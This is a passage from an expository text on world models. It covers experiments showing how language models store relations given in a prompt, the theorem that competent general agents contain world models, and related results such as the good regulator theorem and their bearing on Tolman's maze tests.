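The taxi networks learned one city during training. A language model must also track relations that first appear in a prompt, and behavioural tests such as CogEval do not show how it stores them. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, looked inside 11 openly available models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Each prompt gave two relations among three entities, for example that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter. The model then had to answer a question such as who Carol's grandmother is. The task had 14 versions, including family trees and age comparisons. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

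To find out how the models stored the relations, Qin and colleagues recorded their internal states while they read different prompts, then combined parts of the recordings. In one experiment, the other prompt said that Daisy has a daughter, Eve, and that Eve has a daughter, Fiona. The researchers replaced the state for the first mention of Beth with the state for Eve. If that state contained the fact "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. Eve had taken over Beth's place in the family, so the models store the structure separately from the names. Further experiments suggested that the two simply add up:

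state for an entity ≈ part for its name + part for its role

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the models compute each person's place in the whole family while reading, or store separate links and combine them when a question requires it. They took a prompt in which Alice has a *mother*, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the states for the second relation, up to and including Carol's name, into the original prompt. If these states recorded Carol's place in the family, the model's answer for how Carol is related to Alice should have been "sister". It was mostly "granddaughter", which combines the original first link with the copied second link.

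The models therefore seem to answer mainly by looking up something like a railway diagram, rather than by using a system of coordinates. The clearest exceptions were in the family trees, where the answers sometimes shifted towards the relation in the copied prompt. Qin and colleagues do not know why this happens for only some questions.

They could also insert false facts by changing a small part of what the model had stored. Afterwards, it still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. No single family tree fits both answers. As in the taxi network, this is evidence that the model both stores the information and uses it to answer.

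Whether to call this a cognitive map is partly a matter of definition, because it relates named entities instead of places. The map is also very small, with three entities and two links, and the prompts stated every link, so the models did not have to discover the layout by exploring. Qin and colleagues measured the model's immediate answer to each question. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering can add them to what it has stored, so it may reorganise its map while using it.

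## The theorem that general agents contain world models

Each animal, robot and network so far is a single case, and critics can usually suggest another way it might have passed its test. A mathematical proof could cover every agent at once. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently without building another. The paper proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals contains a world model. If the proof applies to Tolman's tests, his second premise is a theorem and not just the best explanation available.

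### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that the next state will be s′ depends only on the present state s and the action a. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always knows which state it is in. In a maze, the states are places, and if a stiff door opens on seven pushes out of ten, pushing it takes the agent to the other side with P = 0.7. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limit on how wrong they can be.

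The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or at any later time. Several goals can form a sequence, such as "reach the water, then reach the food", whose depth is the number of goals in it. A composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences, and its depth is that of the longest one.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomising. Since bad luck can defeat even a perfect agent, Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best that is possible:

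agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The theorem is about agents that meet a regret bound for every composite goal up to some depth n. The bound requires an agent to achieve each goal with at least (1 − δ) times a perfect agent's probability of success, where δ is called the failure rate. For example, if a perfect agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

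### How to read a probability from the agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for questioning the agent. To find out how often the door opens, an observer sets a goal with two alternatives. Either the agent turns left now and the door then opens on at most k of its next ten pushes, or the agent turns right now and the door opens on more than k of them. The agent can't change how often the door opens, so its first turn is in effect a bet. If P = 0.7, the chances are these:

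| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates P as 7/10. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one of the average. An imperfect agent may switch early or late. With δ = 0.5, it can take the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This allows a mistake when k is 6 or 7, but not when k is 5 or 8. The agent therefore switches at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

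The observer needs to see only the agent's first move, so the agent never has to push the door. The observer gets the whole table of probabilities by repeating the questions for every combination of place, action and result. The procedure is the same for all agents that meet the standard, regardless of how they are built or how they learned.

Each push adds two goals to the sequence, one to reach the door and push it and one for the required result. The first turn adds another, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For goals of depth n, the error satisfies

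|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, which allows 25 pushes, the limit is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Halving the limit takes about four times the depth. If δ is 0.9, the limit is 0.32 at depth 51 but only 0.03 at depth 5,001. So even an agent a tenth as successful as it could be must contain an accurate model if it maintains this standard on very long goals.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the door opens once in a hundred pushes, the limit at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may treat the door as locked. In an ordinary maze, each move always has the same result, so P is 0 or 1, the limit is zero, and one bet on a single push is enough. But the observer must know beforehand that the results never vary, because a perfect agent would make the same bet about a door that opened nine times out of ten.

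### Agents that pursue only the next step

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals have to be achieved at the next step. Even a complete list of such an agent's choices would put no limit on the probability of any action's effects. Whatever the choices are, they would all be optimal in an environment where all the actions available in a state have the same effects, and those effects could have any probabilities.

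The result rules out guaranteed estimates of the probabilities, but an observer who knew that the actions had different effects could still learn something about the environment from the list of the agent's choices. If the agent turns left to get food at the next step, turning left must be at least as likely as turning right to lead to food.

This result doesn't apply to Hull's rat either, because the rat's habits lead it to food many turns away. The rat does lack a range of goals.

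### The experiment

Real agents may do well on most goals and fail completely on a few, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. To see whether the procedure still works, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They used a simpler set of bets, on a run of successes against a run of failures.

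At every level of training, the agents failed completely on some goals. Yet with goals of depth 50, the average error in the estimated probabilities was only 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes.

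However, all these agents were model-based. They had estimated the transition probabilities from their wanderings and used those estimates to plan their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent known to have one. Trying the procedure on a model-free learner would be more informative, because it is unclear whether such a learner has a model.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see where they are

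*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate δ is below one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could toss a coin for every bet, so its choices would carry no information.

Cifuentes also shows that bets on runs are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. For the door with P = 0.7, a perfect agent would rather bet that it opens three times in a row (0.34) than that it stays shut once (0.30), but would rather bet that it stays shut once than that it opens four times in a row (0.24). So P³ is at least 1 − P and P⁴ is at most 1 − P, which puts P between 0.68 and 0.72. These two bets, with a depth of at most nine, give a tighter estimate than bets on ten pushes. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get deeper, almost in proportion to the depth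 instead of its square root.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see where it is, even if every place looks the same. To win the bets in the proof, the agent only has to make the right first move and then wander at random. The goals have no deadline, so it will eventually push the door the required number of times. Cifuentes remarks that the agent only has to understand the arithmetic of which bet is more likely to succeed. It may even achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals refer to the true states of the environment. If they referred to the agent's observations, an agent that saw every place as the same could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might no longer hold if slow success counted for less than fast success.

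### What follows for Tolman's tests

Tolman was interested in rats that reached the food quickly, with few wrong turns. In the environments the theorem covers, a rat that wanders at random will eventually reach the food with probability 1. By the theorem's standard, that rat is perfect at the goal "eventually reach the food", and it stays perfect after an experimenter blocks a corridor, as long as another route remains. A composite goal can include a deadline, such as "be at the food after one step, or after two, or after three", and an agent competent at all goals of a given depth would have to be good at these too. But the proof doesn't use goals with deadlines. It uses bets that test whether an agent knows the odds, and an agent could win them without ever taking a shortcut.

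Latent learning is the closest match for the theorem among Tolman's tests, because it gives the rat a new goal in an unchanged maze. But a rat that heads for newly placed food has shown competence at only one goal, and Spence and Lippitt's rats showed it at two. The proof needs about n composite goals for each transition. That is far fewer than all the goals of depth n, but the goals must cover every transition, including doors on no route to food. A maze with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, so the test would take thousands of goals. Each goal works as a bet on how often an action will have a given result, such as a door opening, and experimenters can't offer a rat that kind of bet.

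A detour test also changes the maze, whereas the theorem assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), comes closer to this case. It proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it can keep its regret low under a large set of changes to its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that handling such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

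If a lamp in the maze is on whenever a gate is open, a rat can predict both perfectly without knowing whether opening the gate switches on the lamp or the lamp makes the gate open. The difference matters only when someone changes the apparatus, for instance by unplugging the lamp. The 2024 result therefore makes adapting to changes the better evidence of a causal model, but again only for an agent that can adapt to a large set of them, and one blocked corridor is a single change.

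So a defender of Tolman can replace the premise "nothing without a map could pass these tests" with one that has been proved, but the premise about the rat must then be much stronger. The rat would have to be competent at a huge range of goals, and a few detour tests cover very little of that range.

The theorem doesn't show how an agent stores the information, even if the agent has the required competence. The imaginary lookup table could list a good first move for every goal and every history. By the theorem, it would then contain a world model, although none of its entries is a probability or a connection between two places. Richens and colleagues accept this. They say they have proved that the model exists in the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. The title of the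 conference version, *General agents need world models*, is easier to misread as a claim that the agent consults its model.

This kind of model also falls short of an internal representation, which must be capable of being wrong. The procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities, within the limit on error, because the agent's success depends on them. Richens and colleagues describe a variation that instead recovers what the agent believes, by replacing success in the real environment with success according to the agent's own model. But this variation assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to prove that there is one.

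The procedure does have an advantage over decoding, because the questioner needs no training on the true states. Richens and colleagues add that intervention experiments risk circular reasoning, because anyone who expects an agent to behave sensibly after an edit to its model already assumes that it has a causal model. That seems too harsh, since the researchers who edited the Manhattan transformer's position didn't have to assume that the edit would work, and in the networks trained on shortest paths it mostly failed.

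Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and they shorten the result to "Agents = World models" on their conference poster. They think this removes a main reason for using model-free methods, since an agent has to learn a model anyway. But the theorem doesn't restrict how the agent learns the model, so model-free training, which taught the Sokoban network to plan, might work just as well.

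### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem with a similar message in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and people have cited it ever since. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that having a model doesn't make a machine conscious, but it accepts that good regulation requires one and says that a thermostat has a model of room temperature.

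Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker result. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must, under several strong assumptions, respond to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby then interpret the list of responses as a model of the system. But the list may contain the same action for every state. A rat that turned left everywhere would have a "model" of its maze in this sense, even though its actions didn't depend on the maze.

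Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof doesn't even cover every good regulator, only those that are not "unnecessarily complex". They prove a replacement theorem, which shows that an observer can attribute consistent beliefs about what is being regulated to any successful regulator. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees and has two states, heating and idle. While it is working properly, it heats only when the room is between 19 and 24 degrees and idles only when the room is between 20 and 25. An observer can then treat the heating state as a belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and the idle state as a belief that it is between 20 and 25. As the thermostat switches on and off, the belief changes in a way that fits what could be happening in the room.

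Virgo and colleagues' own example of a system with a model is a doorstop, which succeeds by staying where it is. It has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, roughly that the door is in one of the positions in which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. They also say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer could attribute a different one. This is a reasonable way to rescue the old theorem, but it gives no reason to think that a rat has a map unless the rat's supposed beliefs change in complicated ways with what it finds. A doorstop would also fail the standard of Richens and colleagues, whose theorem yields numbers that one can check against the environment.

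### How much a policy for one goal contains

*General agents contain world models* is about agents with many goals. A rat in a standard maze has one, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives a measure of how much its behaviour can reveal. Take an environment with N states and m actions, and an agent that earns rewards for being in certain states, with later rewards counting for less. If its policy is the best possible one and never randomises, it contains

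N log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. The proof works by counting. There are m choices in each of N states, so there are mᴺ possible policies. Leaving aside a negligible set of environments in which policies tie, each policy is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments. An observer who starts out completely ignorant and learns which policy is best can therefore rule out all but one part in mᴺ.

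With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so a perfect policy for one reward determines very little about most of them. But it does contain some information, and so do Hull's habits. By the same counting, a rat with a correct habit for each of the fourteen junctions in Tolman and Honzik's maze has 14 bits of information about that maze. The information is accurate and guides the rat to the food, but it is only a list of turns.

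A rat that could head for any place in the maze would need a list like this for each destination. The lists would overlap, since routes to neighbouring places share most of their turns, and a map might store them more compactly. But neither this result nor the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires the agent to store its information compactly.
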